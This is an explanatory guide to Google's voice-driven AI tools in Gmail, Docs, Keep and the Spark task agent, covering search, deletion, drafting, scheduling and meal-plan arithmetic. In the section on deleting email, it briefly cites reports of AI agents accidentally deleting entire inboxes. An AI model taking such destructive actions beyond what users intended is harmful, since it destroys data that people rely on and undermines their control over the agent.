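Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest technology companies, known as gatekeepers, from using personal data from a designated service in their other, separate services unless the user specifically consents. The Next Web explained that Search and YouTube are designated services, but Gmail and Photos are not. The rule therefore applies more clearly to Gemini's use of someone's YouTube history than to its use of their email. Google says Personal Intelligence reads nothing until the user connects an app. The Next Web did not report whether regulators accept that step as specific consent.

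Under a settlement with the European Commission, Google must let rival assistants on Android offer functions comparable to Gemini's by July 2027, including spoken wake commands and actions inside apps. The Next Web argued that each new Gemini Live ability adds to what Google must let rivals build. With that access, an Android user in the EU could ask another company's assistant to handle tasks inside apps, and that company's data rules would apply to the conversation.

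## Finding and sorting email by voice

Gmail Live and Gemini Live can both find an email, but Google has announced commands for starring, archiving and deleting messages only for Gemini Live.

### When to speak and when to type

Gmail Live is most useful when the answer is in the inbox but the user doesn't know which words to search for. It can also combine details from several threads, as Mehta reported, which helps if a hotel confirmed a booking in one thread and changed the dates in another.

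Google demonstrated Gmail Live before its May conference with a question that depended on the difference between a "field trip" and a "trip". A keyword search for "trip" could return both a museum visit and the family's flights. Google chose the demonstration, so it doesn't show how often Gmail Live gets such questions right. The Next Web's *Google wants you to talk to your Gmail inbox* (2026) reported that Gmail Live can infer which contact a user means without hearing a name, and that Ask Photos, Google's AI search for photo collections, had drawn so many complaints about accuracy that Google added an option to return to the old search. Gmail has kept its keyword search alongside Gmail Live.

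Typing can be faster for simple lookups, as eWeek's *Google Begins Testing Gmail Live Voice Search on Android, iOS* (2026) pointed out. Someone who knows an order number or an unusual surname can type it in a few seconds, while Gmail Live takes a moment to process a question and then speak the answer. Keyword search also lists the matching messages, so the user can see how many there are.

Typed search is better for exact conditions, too. Tom's Guide's *I'm using Gemini now for my Gmail* describes an earlier test of typed Gemini on an iPhone. When asked for old emails with large attachments, Gemini returned every email with an attachment, all from the current month. Typing "has:attachment larger:10M older_than:1y" into Gmail's search bar finds emails that have attachments, are larger than 10 megabytes and are more than a year old.

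Google saves transcripts of Gmail Live sessions in the Gemini for Workspace history, according to eWeek. Someone who asked for a door code on the way to a holiday flat could look it up there later.

### A morning session in Gemini Live

A parent who wants to sort email with Gemini Live while making breakfast has to unlock the phone first, because Gemini Live can't start on a locked screen. It can continue after the phone locks if the user has allowed Gemini on the lock screen.

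The parent begins by asking, "What's my daily brief?" Gemini then chooses which of the day's many emails, appointments and unfinished tasks to mention. The written brief starts with "Top of mind", which covers tasks that need attention soon. Other items with dates follow under "FYI", and "Looking ahead" suggests next steps towards longer-term goals (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*). Google dropped the subscription requirement in the US in September, but users still have to turn on Personal Intelligence and Memory and connect Google Workspace.

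Reviewers found the written brief uneven in what it included. For Android Authority's *I wanted Gemini Daily Brief to be great*, the reviewer used it for a few days in May. It kept bringing up emails the reviewer had ignored on purpose, such as requests to review account sign-ins, and two days in a row it recommended exploring the features of a phone the reviewer was testing. The reviewer wanted it to rank tasks by priority.

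A longer trial had better results at first. In The Blaze's *Google's new daily helper knows all about you* (2026), the brief reminded a writer to collect an interviewee's answers before submitting an article. Later it suggested research for articles the writer had already sent to an editor through another company's messaging app, where Gemini couldn't see them. A parent who arranges school pick-ups in a separate chat app could have the same problem. If an item seems out of date, the user can open the written brief and tap "More" below the item to see its source.

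The brief may also leave out ordinary new messages, so the parent next asks, "Any new emails?" "New" could mean unread, received today or received since the last conversation, and it may or may not include a shop's latest offer. Google hasn't explained how Gemini interprets the word. "Which unread emails have arrived since six last night?" is less ambiguous.

In its general help page on connected apps, Google recommends mentioning Gmail or email in the first question of each conversation. Follow-up questions don't need it. Google also says there that Gemini can't count Gmail messages. The page seems to predate the August update, but checking the unread count in Gmail itself is still safer.

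The parent then asks one of Joshi's sample questions, "Are there any urgent emails from the kids' school today?" It sounds simple, but Gemini has to settle three things:

- **The school.** Two children may attend different schools, and a teacher may write from a personal-looking address. The sports club may use the school's name without belonging to it. Past chats could help Gemini work this out, but naming the school is more reliable.
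- **Urgency.** A message headed "URGENT: last chance for yearbooks" may matter less than a polite note about a change to the bus route. Gemini has to judge what happens if the parent doesn't respond.
- **The day.** "Today" could describe when the email arrived or when the parent has to act. If Gemini searches only today's messages, it will miss Monday's email about a form due this afternoon.

A better question would be "Has Harper Elementary sent anything in the past two weeks that I need to do today or tomorrow?" It names the sender and replaces "urgent" with a deadline Gemini can look for.

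When Gemini summarises three messages, it has to pick out what the parent must do about each one and by when. It could get this wrong because, as Google warns, it may use an earlier email when there is a more recent one. Google advises users to check the listed sources. The help page also says Gemini can't access images in Gmail. If that still applies, Gemini may miss a date that the school has put only in a picture of a poster.

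The parent can now say, "Star the one about the permission form." Starring is a good first action because it leaves the message in the inbox and makes it easy to find later. If Gemini stars the wrong message, the parent can remove the star. They could also ask for a calendar event, which Gemini would pass to Spark.

### Deleting, archiving and getting messages back

Before the August update, Gemini couldn't delete emails, and Android Authority put this first in a list of basic tasks it couldn't do. Now that Gemini can delete emails, it may remove a message the user needs if it misunderstands a request.

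Google has not said whether Gemini Live asks for confirmation before deleting an email. Kim said Spark is designed to ask before "high-stakes actions", such as sending emails and adding calendar events, but Gemini Live may delete a message without involving Spark. The permission settings for connected apps may give the user a chance to object, though someone who has chosen "Always allow" probably won't be asked each time.

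Google's plans for Gmail make some kind of approval step plausible. In March, Gmail's product head, Blake Barnes, described news stories about AI agents accidentally deleting entire inboxes as a cautionary tale. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* that Barnes expected Gmail to move from suggesting actions for approval to carrying out some of them automatically. Barnes was describing a general direction, months before Gemini Live got its delete command.

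Users can add a confirmation step by splitting the command in two. They first ask, "Which messages would you delete? Give me the senders and subjects." If the list is right, they say, "Delete those three." This is safer than saying "delete the newsletters", which could also delete a school newsletter with the term dates.

If Gemini Live does the wrong thing, Google says users can tap "Undo" or ask Gemini to undo the action, but only while Gemini Live is open on the screen. If the parent has switched to a recipe and left Gemini Live running in the background, they have to reverse the change in the app itself. The help page covers actions in general and doesn't mention deleted emails, so it makes sense to try undoing a deletion on an unimportant message first.

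Gmail also normally keeps deleted messages in Trash, called Bin in some countries, for 30 days before erasing them. Google hasn't confirmed that Gemini Live's delete command works the same way, though it most likely does. To recover a message, the user opens Trash from Gmail's menu, opens the message and moves it to the inbox. A Gmail search doesn't include Trash unless the user adds "in:trash".

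For a first attempt at clearing out email by voice, "archive" is a safer command than "delete" because it only takes a message out of the inbox. Gmail keeps the message under "All Mail" with no time limit, and an ordinary search still finds it. If someone replies, the conversation usually returns to the inbox.

### Why a missed message matters more than a false alarm

In an invented example, a user has 60 unread messages, 5 of them urgent. They ask Gemini Live for the urgent ones, and it lists 6, only 4 of which are urgent.

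| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini names it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini leaves it out | 1 | 53 | 54 |
| Total | 5 | 55 | 60 |

Precision, the share of messages named by Gemini that are urgent, is 4 of 6 here, or 67%. Recall, the share of urgent messages that Gemini names, is 4 of 5, or 80%.

Missing the fifth urgent message can do more harm than the two false alarms, even though these two figures make precision look like the bigger problem. The user hears the false alarms and can dismiss each in a few seconds, but hears nothing about the missed message. If it asks for a signed form by noon, they may learn of it only when their child can't join the trip.

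To find the missing message, the user would have to look through the 54 that Gemini left out. Opening 10 of them at random would give only about a 19% chance of finding it. Scanning all the senders and subject lines on screen would work better, but would use up much of the time the voice command saved.

Gemini sorted 57 of the 60 messages correctly (95%), but overall accuracy doesn't show how well it found the urgent ones. Only five messages were urgent, so an assistant that labeled every message "not urgent" would still get 55 right (92%) while missing all five.

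To improve recall, the user can ask a broader question, such as "Which messages might need a reply or a decision this week?" If Gemini now names 12 messages, including all 5 urgent ones, precision falls to 5 of 12, or 42%, but recall rises to 100%. The user has to listen to six more summaries, but that is worth it to catch the form.

If the user then says, "Archive everything else," Gemini would move the missed message out of the inbox with the other 53, making it harder to find. If they say "delete" instead, the message will probably be permanently deleted after 30 days, and the user has no reason to look for it before then. Archiving one kind of message at a time, such as receipts from a particular shop, is safer.

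AI Inbox, which has to make the same kind of judgement for its on-screen summary, missed messages in one test. In Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026), the reviewer and their partner sometimes received the same email, but AI Inbox highlighted it for only one of them. They could notice the omission because they had two lists to compare, which someone listening alone doesn't have.

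AI Inbox also picked out a warning about unauthorised parking that the same reviewer might otherwise have missed, in an email with the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall". The reviewer concluded that the feature works as a safety net but that people can't count on it for important dates. It makes sense to use Gemini Live's list of urgent messages the same way.

### What hands-on tests have found

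There appears to be no published systematic accuracy test of Gmail Live or of inbox management in Gemini Live. Little hands-on experience with Gmail Live has been published, and reviewers don't seem to have tested Gemini Live's sorting commands in any detail.

Droid Life (2026) tried the beta of Gmail Live for about five minutes in June. The reviewer asked about pickleball paddles they had sold, a place where the family had spent a holiday and changes to their child's swimming schedule. Gmail Live gave basic recaps, and the reviewer found talking to an AI for such information "mostly pointless". The review didn't report whether the answers were correct, so it is better evidence of how useful the feature felt than of how accurate it was. Google has since released newer voice models.

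SlashGear's *I Tried Gemini For My Email. Here's Why I Don't Trust It* describes an older test of typed Gemini in Gmail. When asked for the latest news of a FedEx parcel, Gemini reported a customs update from about three months earlier, although a new update had arrived three minutes before. Google warns about this mistake on its help page. Gmail Live may do better, but anyone who hears a parcel update or a gate number should check the date of the source email.

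Barnes told Lichtenberg that Google internally tests its AI features in Gmail on a wide range of inputs to check that the output matches the facts, but the interview included no test scores.

Users can test how well Gemini Live finds urgent messages in their own inbox. Before asking it for them, they read their unread messages and list the urgent ones, then compare the two lists. One morning isn't enough, because with five urgent messages a single miss lowers the share found by 20 percentage points. Twenty such mornings would give 100 urgent messages and a much better idea of how many Gemini tends to miss.

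## Drafting documents and taking notes by talking

Docs Live and Keep Live write their own text from what the speaker says rather than transcribing it word for word. Either can leave out a point or add one the speaker didn't make, and the text may still look finished.

### How to draft a document with Docs Live

Docs Live suits moments when someone has to start a document on their phone, such as straight after a meeting, according to HelenTech's *Google ドキュメントの Docs Live、Workspace ユーザー向けに展開。現時点では英語のみ* (2026). The suggested uses there include progress reports, client proposals, event plans and talking points for a presentation. A session has seven steps:

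1. Tap the new document button at the bottom right and choose "Create with voice". The prompt "Start talking to create a document" appears, as a screenshot in GadgetBond's *Google rolls out Docs Live for Android and iPhone* (2026) shows.
2. Name the kind of document and its purpose.
3. Talk through the ideas in any order.
4. Allow or refuse access to Gmail, Drive, Chat and the web.
5. Check the recap of the information that Docs Live has gathered.
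6. Let it generate the document.
7. Read the draft and ask for changes.

Naming the kind of document matters because the same ramble could become several different ones. Two minutes of talk about a caterer's menus and prices, recorded just after a phone call, could become a summary of what the caterer offered or a proposal recommending one of the menus. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Docs on Android is getting a Gemini Live-like upgrade* that Docs Live formats the document to suit the type the user names. It also helps to mention the reader, for example "a one-page summary for my manager, who wasn't on the call".

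Google hasn't explained when Docs Live asks for permission to use other apps, or whether a user can allow Gmail but refuse Drive. A user who refuses permission has to say every name, date and price aloud, which takes longer but keeps old files and unrelated emails out of the draft.

People who have allowed access can still try to limit it with an instruction. For typed requests in Docs, Google gives the example of asking for a paragraph "using only information from the web". Saying "Use only what I've just told you" might work the same way in Docs Live. The model could misapply the instruction, so refusing access is safer for anything confidential.

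Docs Live can also help refine the tone, Kim said. It may rewrite whole sentences in response to a request like "make it friendlier", so the user should recheck the figures and names.

It is less clear whether Docs Live can work on an existing document. In May, 9to5Google's *Docs Live and voice AI in Google Keep let you talk* (2026) described it as a way to create and edit documents. But the launch descriptions focus on first drafts, and the only published way to open it is the button for a new document.

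### The career day talk

Google demonstrated Docs Live at I/O with a software engineer who had to give a talk at their old high school the next day. PCWorld's *Google is turning the brain dump into a productivity feature* (2026) printed the spoken request, which is about 130 words long and changes direction several times. The engineer wants talking points but isn't sure where to start. They ask for their résumé from Drive, worry that it might be boring, and ask for "some funny analogies" to keep the students interested. Then they remember an email from the school whose subject was "something like career day logistics", and ask for the time and place at the top of the document.

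In a follow-up, the speaker asked for certain details in a table, and Gemini made one.

The table below uses this request to show where mistakes could occur. These mistakes are hypothetical, and none appeared in the reports of the demonstration.

| Step | Possible mistake | How the engineer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Docs Live takes "that might be boring" as a reason to skip the résumé | The recap contains nothing about past jobs |
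| Looking up sources | It finds an old résumé, or the school's email from last year | The recap has an old job title, or the original email has the wrong date |
| Making the recap | It gives the time the talk starts as the time to arrive | The original email gives two times |
| Generating the draft | It adds a project the engineer never worked on | The project is in the draft but not in the recap or the résumé |
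| Revising | The new table leaves out the room number | The earlier draft has a detail that the table lacks |

If Docs Live uses a wrong source when it looks things up, the resulting mistake should already be visible in the recap, but the engineer may not recognize it. They would know that a job title was out of date, but they asked for the arrival time because they didn't know it, so a 9:30 taken from last year's email would look reasonable. To check the time, they have to open the email. Gmail Live links to its source emails, but Google's descriptions of Docs Live don't mention any links, so finding the right message may take a separate search.

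Docs Live is most likely to invent details later, when it expands a few facts into full paragraphs. A résumé line such as "worked on payment software" could become a story about rescuing a shop's website on its busiest day. The engineer could approve an accurate recap and still get that story in the draft, so they need to read the draft too.

The Next Web's *Google wants you to talk to Docs, Keep, and Gmail* (2026) described the request for analogies as a request for "humorous anecdotes". An analogy, such as comparing a software bug to a typo in a recipe, can be invented, but an anecdote in a talk about someone's career normally has to be true. If Docs Live confused the two as The Next Web did, it might make up events from the engineer's life. Someone who wants a true story would do better to tell it during the session.

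Google also made the task in its demonstration fairly easy. PCWorld noticed that the speaker told Gemini which documents to use. If the speaker had asked for "everything I need for tomorrow's talk", Docs Live would have had to work out that a résumé and a school email were relevant. Until there is better evidence that it does this well, it is safer for users to name their sources, as the speaker did. Using the actual date instead of "tomorrow" is also clearer, especially in a document that other people will read later.

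### Making and changing notes with Keep Live

In Keep Live, the user taps the Live button above "Create a note" and starts talking. A preview of the note appears after a few seconds, and the user can correct it aloud, for example by saying "make that two lemons". In the version Google previewed in May, the user finished by tapping "Save to Keep".

Android Authority got an unfinished version working in June and found three buttons at the bottom of the screen for muting the microphone, sending the instructions and cancelling them. Muting would be useful when someone nearby starts talking. The released version may have a different layout.

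The pesto and bananas examples both show Keep Live carrying out an intention, but for "ingredients for pesto pasta" it also has to supply information the user never gave. Payne (2026) explained in *Google brings voice-first ‘Live’ capabilities to Gmail, Google Docs, and Keep* that the result is an itemised checklist. To produce one, Keep Live has to choose a recipe. It might list pine nuts for a household that always uses walnuts, or olive oil for one that already has plenty. A more precise request would be "ingredients for pesto pasta for six, without nuts, and we already have oil".

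When a user asks Keep Live to add bananas, it has to find the right list. That is simple if there is only one grocery list, but someone who also shops for a grandparent may have two. The bananas could then end up on the wrong one unless the user names the list.

Recording the user's words would avoid both mistakes, but the user would have to look up a recipe or open the right list themselves.

Users can also ask Keep Live to check off items. "Check off bananas" is a clearer command than "I've got the bananas", which could mean the user wants the item checked off, deleted or left alone.

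One session can produce several notes. In Google's example at I/O, according to Droid Life's *Google Docs and Keep Get Live Talking Experiences Too* (2026), someone made a birthday list, a shopping list for a recipe and a to-do list for painting a room. This saves opening three notes, but it gives Keep Live more chances to put an item in the wrong one. For example, "oh, and I need tape" could mean tape for wrapping presents or for protecting the skirting boards. Saying "Add masking tape to the painting list" specifies both the tape and the list.

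The painting list may also mix the user's items with the model's, because Keep itself can fill in the steps for painting a room, as PCWorld explained. Both kinds of item look the same on the list. The user may later forget who suggested sanding the walls, a step that could be unnecessary in some rooms.

Adding to an existing list needs more care than making a new one because mistakes are harder to spot. An extra line in a list of thirty items can go unnoticed until someone buys the wrong thing. Google has help pages on finding a note's version history, which may show what the list contained before.

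Keep Live may also send reminders to Google Tasks, as it did in the version Android Authority tried. If a reminder isn't in Keep, checking Tasks before asking again can avoid a duplicate.

### Voice typing is a different feature

Google Docs also has an older feature called voice typing, which is easy to mistake for Docs Live. Tom's Guide's *How to use Google’s new "Docs Live" voice feature* describes voice typing but calls it Docs Live. In its instructions, users open a blank document, choose "Voice typing" from the Tools menu, click a microphone icon and dictate. They say "comma" or "question mark" to add punctuation, and "new paragraph" to start a new paragraph.

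Those instructions work, but they lead to dictation. If the engineer gave the career day request to voice typing, the document would contain the request, including "Oh, actually", but no talking points. The guide then suggests editing the text with Gemini, which brings the result closer to a Docs Live draft, but the user has to start that step separately.

The menus are the easiest way to tell the features apart. Voice typing is under Tools on a computer, and Docs Live is under "Create with voice" in the phone app. They also process speech differently. With voice typing, the browser controls the speech-to-text service and sends the text to Docs, according to Google's *Type & edit with your voice*. Voice typing works in Chrome, Edge and Safari.

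Google has two other voice tools somewhere between dictation and the Live features. Keep has long had voice memos, which Google says save a transcript with the audio. Rambler, part of Google's phone keyboard, removes filler words and handles switches between languages. Android Authority's *You can now talk your way through Gmail, Docs, and Keep* (2026) contrasted Rambler's polished text with the organised notes and lists from Keep Live.

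| Tool | Where it works | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Voice typing | Google Docs in a computer's browser | The spoken words, with spoken punctuation |
| Keep voice memo | Keep app on Android and iOS | The spoken words and an audio file |
| Rambler | Google's phone keyboard | The spoken text, tidied up |
| Keep Live | Keep app on Android | Notes and lists based on what the user wants |
| Docs Live | Docs app on Android and iOS | A structured draft, possibly with details from other sources |

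Voice typing is better when the exact words matter, as in a quotation or a condolence letter. A voice memo is useful for directions or a phone number, because the user can play the recording if the text looks wrong. Google's descriptions of Keep Live don't mention a saved recording.

### Does speaking save time?

People can enter short messages on a phone much faster by speaking than by typing. The best-known evidence is a 2016 study by Ruan and colleagues, *Speech Is 3x Faster than Typing for English and Mandarin Text Entry on Mobile Devices*, in which 32 people, half using English and half Mandarin, entered short phrases on an iPhone by voice and with the keyboard. Speech was 3.0 times as fast as typing in English, with a 20.4% lower error rate, and 2.8 times as fast in Mandarin, with a 63.4% lower error rate.

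A later journal version of the study reported English speeds of 153 words per minute for speech and 52 for typing. It also found that people corrected fewer mistakes when speaking than when typing, but left slightly more errors in the final text (1.30% compared with 0.79%).

The participants copied phrases in a quiet laboratory, so they never had to decide what to say. Speech recognition and phone keyboards have both changed since then. The study is good evidence that speech is a fast way to enter known words, but it can't show how long it takes to write a proposal.

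In *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription*, Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020) had people compose their own text as well as copy existing text. Speech was faster than typing for both, but by a smaller margin for composing. This makes sense, because talking quickly doesn't shorten the time people spend thinking about what to say.

Neither study involved an AI model that rewrites what people say. Lin, Warner and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Rambler: Supporting Writing With Speech via LLM-Assisted Gist Manipulation*. Their prototype, which shares its name with Google's keyboard feature, shows the gist of each spoken paragraph and lets the writer respeak, split or merge paragraphs. Twelve people tried both the prototype and an ordinary speech-to-text editor combined with ChatGPT. The prototype gave them more control over the content and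 made it easier to revise repeatedly.

That result supports checking a recap before Docs Live writes the full document, but it comes from a small study of a different tool. The study compared two ways of writing by voice, so it doesn't show whether either is faster than typing.

With Docs Live, the time saved also depends on what the user would have typed instead. Google (2026) introduced an upgraded typed feature in April, "Help me create", which writes first drafts from files, emails, chats and the web. The engineer could have typed a request like this:

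> Write talking points for my career day talk as a software engineer. Use my résumé from Drive. Add funny analogies. Put details from the "career day logistics" email first.

At the English speeds from the journal version, the 130-word request would take about 50 seconds to speak and two and a half minutes to type on a phone. Typing the 29-word version would take only about 33 seconds, which is faster than speaking the longer one even though typing takes three times as long per word.

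This comparison leaves out the time the engineer needs to work out those 29 words. Someone who already knows what they want could do it at once, but others may benefit from talking for a minute first. The Next Web similarly described voice as a way to make longer and more complex requests than most people would bother to type. Docs Live should therefore save the most time when the user's ideas are still disorganised.

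The user then has to check the draft, which takes about as long whether they spoke or typed the request. This may take longer than checking their own writing, where they already know the source of each fact. If Docs Live saves ten minutes of writing but the user spends twelve extra minutes confirming prices in old emails, the proposal is finished two minutes later. For an agenda that four colleagues will only glance at, a quick read may be enough, and the user keeps most of the time saved.

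### Early hands-on reports

Reviewers don't appear to have published a test of how accurate Docs Live's drafts or Keep Live's notes are. Android Authority's early look at Keep Live covered its buttons and abilities but not the quality of its notes. PCWorld's account of Docs Live describes Google's own demonstration.

Tom's Guide credited voice typing with making it "effortless" to compose emails in Docs Live, so its praise isn't evidence about Docs Live's drafts.

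People have more experience with voice typing itself. A guide on MacSurfer found it very accurate but reported a delay between giving a command and seeing the result. It recommended voice typing for notes, agendas, meeting summaries and first drafts of emails, but not for longer texts with many changes. Docs Live should avoid some of these problems because the user doesn't have to dictate each paragraph break, though a long series of spoken revisions could still be slow.

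People who write the same kind of document every week, such as a progress report, can compare Docs Live with typing by alternating between the two for a couple of months. They could time each report from opening the app until the report is ready to send, including any time spent looking up facts they didn't supply themselves. Comparing only one pair of reports could mislead, since one week may have had less to report.

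## Giving longer jobs to Spark: outlines, meal plans and grocery lists

Docs Live needs the user to stay and talk. Spark does most of its work after the conversation ends, so it suits jobs that have many steps or repeat every week.

Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that Google merged Spark into the main Gemini chat on 12 October and put it behind a button labelled "Task". On 17 November, Google made Spark, previously only for subscribers, free in six countries. In early December, Simons (2026) reported in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* that 184 more markets were getting it.

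Free users may not be able to start a job through Gemini Live. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) gives them instructions for the button in the app, texts and emails, but not for Gemini Live. If Gemini Live won't start the job, they can switch to Tasks on the home screen and dictate the request there.

### How Spark carries out a job

Suppose someone back from a work trip asks Gemini Live to find the receipts in their email and list them in a spreadsheet. Gemini Live has to identify this as a job for Spark. If it doesn't, the user can say "start a task", according to the marketing consultancy INSIDEA's guide *Gemini Spark (Now Called Task)* (2026).

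Gemini Live then organises what the user said and passes it to Spark, according to *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (Oberoi, 2026). Spark may therefore receive a tidied version of the request. If Gemini Live drops "only the ones from Leeds", Spark could list the wrong receipts even if it correctly follows the request it receives.

Next, Spark breaks the job into steps. A panel beside the task's conversation marks each step as completed, current or planned. The panel also lists the files Spark has read or changed, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. For the receipts, Spark would search Gmail, read the messages, copy the amounts and build the spreadsheet. If Spark needs a website, it can use a browser on Google's computers, but the user may have to take over when the site asks for a password.

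When Google launched Spark in May, it ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google's Antigravity software coordinated the work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's new Gemini Spark is an always-on AI agent* (2026). The free version now runs on a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Rijo's *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026). Subscribers may be using a different model, since INSIDEA's guide, written when Spark still required a paid plan, mentions a menu for changing it. A separate live voice model processes the spoken request, so the speech benchmarks don't measure how well Spark does the job.

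Joshi said Spark remembers the user's goals as it works. Google hasn't explained this memory in detail, but users can see two parts of it, the earlier instructions kept in the task's conversation and the instructions a schedule stores for each future run.

Spark runs in Google's data centres, so it keeps working when the user closes the app. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) says it also keeps working when the laptop is closed or the phone is locked. Google's help pages are inconsistent about devices that are switched off completely. According to one, Spark will carry on, but according to the other, schedules won't run. Jobs that use Chrome on the user's computer need that computer to stay awake. For anything important, it is safest to leave the phone on overnight and check in the morning that the job ran.

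### Approvals, limits and stopping a job

According to Google's help page, Spark should ask for confirmation before it sends emails, buys things, submits web forms or modifies the user's data. The detailed rules on modifying data are narrower. Users have to approve edits to shared documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suggests that Spark may edit private ones without asking. Google also warns that Spark can change many items in a private Google Tasks list at once without confirmation. Someone with a carefully kept recipe file may want to tell Spark not to edit it, or give Spark a copy.

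A job that needs approval may also be late. If Spark has to email a summary at 6 a.m. but the user is asleep, the email will probably wait for approval. But Google warns that users who are offline when a scheduled job runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

Scheduled tasks can start at a set time, when a certain kind of email arrives or when there is news on a topic. Run times are approximate, and Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* advises against using schedules for anything urgent, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. Schedules stay in the time zone where the user created them, so a 7 a.m. summary set up in New York would arrive at noon in London.

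Users can have up to 15 tasks running at once and 50 active schedules. Each account also has a usage allowance, and complex jobs use more of it. A scheduled job won't start if the allowance has run out or 15 tasks are already running. *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that free schedules run at most once a day, which is frequent enough for a weekly meal plan.

The user can change a job by telling Spark in the task's conversation what to do differently, or stop it by pressing the stop button. Stopping doesn't undo finished steps, so the user has to open the affected file through the link in Spark's confirmation and correct it there.

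Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, reports that the app's side menu has a "Scheduled" entry for current and past jobs. On a computer, users can pause, edit or delete a schedule, or choose "Run now" to test it. Deleting a task's conversation also deletes its schedules, so someone clearing out old chats could accidentally cancel their meal plan.

### Work in Sheets, Drive and Keep

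Joshi's announcement left it unclear what Spark could do with a spreadsheet, but according to Google's help page, Spark can build, format and edit one, including its formulas. In Drive, it can search for, read, rename and delete files. Google's list doesn't include moving files between folders.

Asking Spark to "tidy up my Drive" is risky because the main ways it could do so are renaming and deleting files. A better first request is "List the files I haven't opened this year, but don't change anything."

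Spark can also keep a spreadsheet up to date. In one of Google's sample prompts, Spark adds flight and hotel details to a sheet called "My Bali Trip Itinerary" whenever a booking confirmation arrives. Over several weeks, the user might miss a mistake. For example, if a hotel sends a corrected confirmation, Spark might add a second row instead of replacing the first. The user could ask Spark to include the booking number in each row to make duplicates easy to find.

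Spark has been able to use Keep since 29 June, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). It can find notes and create new private ones, but Google doesn't list adding items to an existing note among its features. Spark can therefore save a grocery list to Keep as a new note, which the user may have to share with the household. Keep Live is the better choice for adding bananas to a list the family already uses.

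### Turning a spoken brainstorm into an outline

In this invented example, someone walking home talks to Gemini Live about an idea for a residents' meeting:

> Okay, the tool library. Half the street owns a drill and nobody uses it. We could keep everything in the church hall, or, no, the hall's damp, the school shed. People pay maybe ten pounds a year? Or nothing, I don't know. Sam says insurance is the real problem, somebody cuts their hand and then what. Start small anyway, like twenty tools. Oh, and a repair evening once a month, that's how you'd get people through the door. The meeting's on the 14th, so I need to sound like I've thought about it.

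A good outline in Docs might look like this:

> Tool library: outline for the meeting on the 14th
>
> 1. Why we need it: many of us own tools we hardly use
> 2. How to start: about 20 tools, kept in the school shed
> 3. How to attract members: a repair evening once a month
> 4. What we still have to decide
>    - Insurance: what happens if a borrower gets hurt?
>    - Membership: £10 a year or free?

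The outline leaves out the church hall because the speaker rejected it, and keeps the membership fee as a question, as it was in the ramble. A worse outline could state that membership will cost £10 a year. It would look more finished, but the speaker might then present a passing thought to the whole street as a decision.

Some choices are a matter of judgement. Sam thinks insurance is the main problem, so perhaps it should come first, but starting a short talk with a cut hand might put people off. Spark can only follow the speaker's preference if they mention it.

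The instructions "Keep my doubts as questions" and "Don't add points I didn't make" would help here. The speaker can also ask Gemini Live to repeat the main points before it starts the task. Much like the recap in Docs Live, this gives them a chance to catch a misunderstanding early.

| | Spark | Docs Live |
|---|---|---|
| What the user does while it works | Anything else | Stays in the conversation |
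| When the user can correct it | During the job or afterwards | Before and after it writes the draft |
| Where it can look things up | Workspace, the web and other connected apps | Gmail, Drive, Chat and the web |
| Whether it can repeat the job | Yes, on a schedule | Google hasn't announced this |

Spark is better for outlines that need research. The speaker could ask it to find out how three other tool libraries handle insurance, a job that might take too long for a live conversation. Docs Live is better when the wording depends on the speaker's reactions, as in a difficult letter to a neighbour.

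If Spark misunderstands the ramble, correcting a six-line outline takes a minute, but a ten-page proposal may need rewriting. For a long document, the user can first ask Spark for an outline, correct it and then ask for the full text.

### Planning a week of meals

Oberoi gave a sample request for Joshi's meal plan example: a week of high-protein vegetarian dinners, including "that one recipe I recently saved". The request should produce both the plan and the grocery list in a Google Doc.

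Such a plan requires a lot of simple arithmetic. Suppose a family of four wants three dinners with at least 20 grams of protein per portion. Their recipe file contains a lentil curry for two, a chickpea and feta bake for six and tofu noodles for four. Spark has to double the curry and cut the bake by a third.

| Recipe | Servings in the file | Main ingredients for four people | Protein per portion |
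|---|---:|---|---:|
| Lentil curry | 2 | 400 g dried lentils, 2 onions, 2 tins of tomatoes, 200 g spinach | 24 g |
| Chickpea and feta bake | 6 | 2 tins of chickpeas, 200 g feta, 2 onions, 2 tins of tomatoes | 16 g |
| Tofu noodles | 4 | 560 g tofu, 300 g dried noodles, 1 onion, 200 g spinach | 29 g |

These figures count only the main sources of protein and use typical values per 100 grams: 24 grams for dried lentils, 7 for drained chickpeas, 15 for feta, 14 for firm tofu and 12 for dried noodles. The bake's two tins of chickpeas hold 480 grams drained, which provide 33.6 grams of protein, and the feta adds 30 grams. That is about 16 grams for each of the four portions, so the bake misses the target. A third tin of chickpeas would raise each portion to just over 20 grams.

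Spark then has to merge the ingredients. The final list has 400 g of lentils, 3 tins of chickpeas, 200 g of feta, 560 g of tofu, 300 g of noodles, 5 onions, 4 tins of tomatoes and 400 g of spinach.

First, Spark could choose the wrong recipe. "The one I recently saved" is ambiguous if the user saved two that week or edited an old one yesterday. Giving the file's name and the recipe's title avoids this.

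Scaling mistakes can be hard to spot. If Spark forgot to scale anything, the list would still have the right totals of five onions and four tins of tomatoes, because the curry's shortage would cancel out the bake's surplus. You could spot the mistake from the lentils, since the list would have only 200 grams. Spark could also overstate the bake's protein by dividing the six-person recipe's total among four people. That gives 24 grams per portion, which would appear to meet the target.

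Using the wrong weight can cause the same false result. A standard 400-gram tin contains only about 240 grams of drained chickpeas. If Spark counts the full weight of two tins, the bake appears to have 21.5 grams of protein per portion, and the family doesn't buy the third tin it needs. Lentils can cause a similar error, because cooked lentils have much less protein per 100 grams than dried ones.

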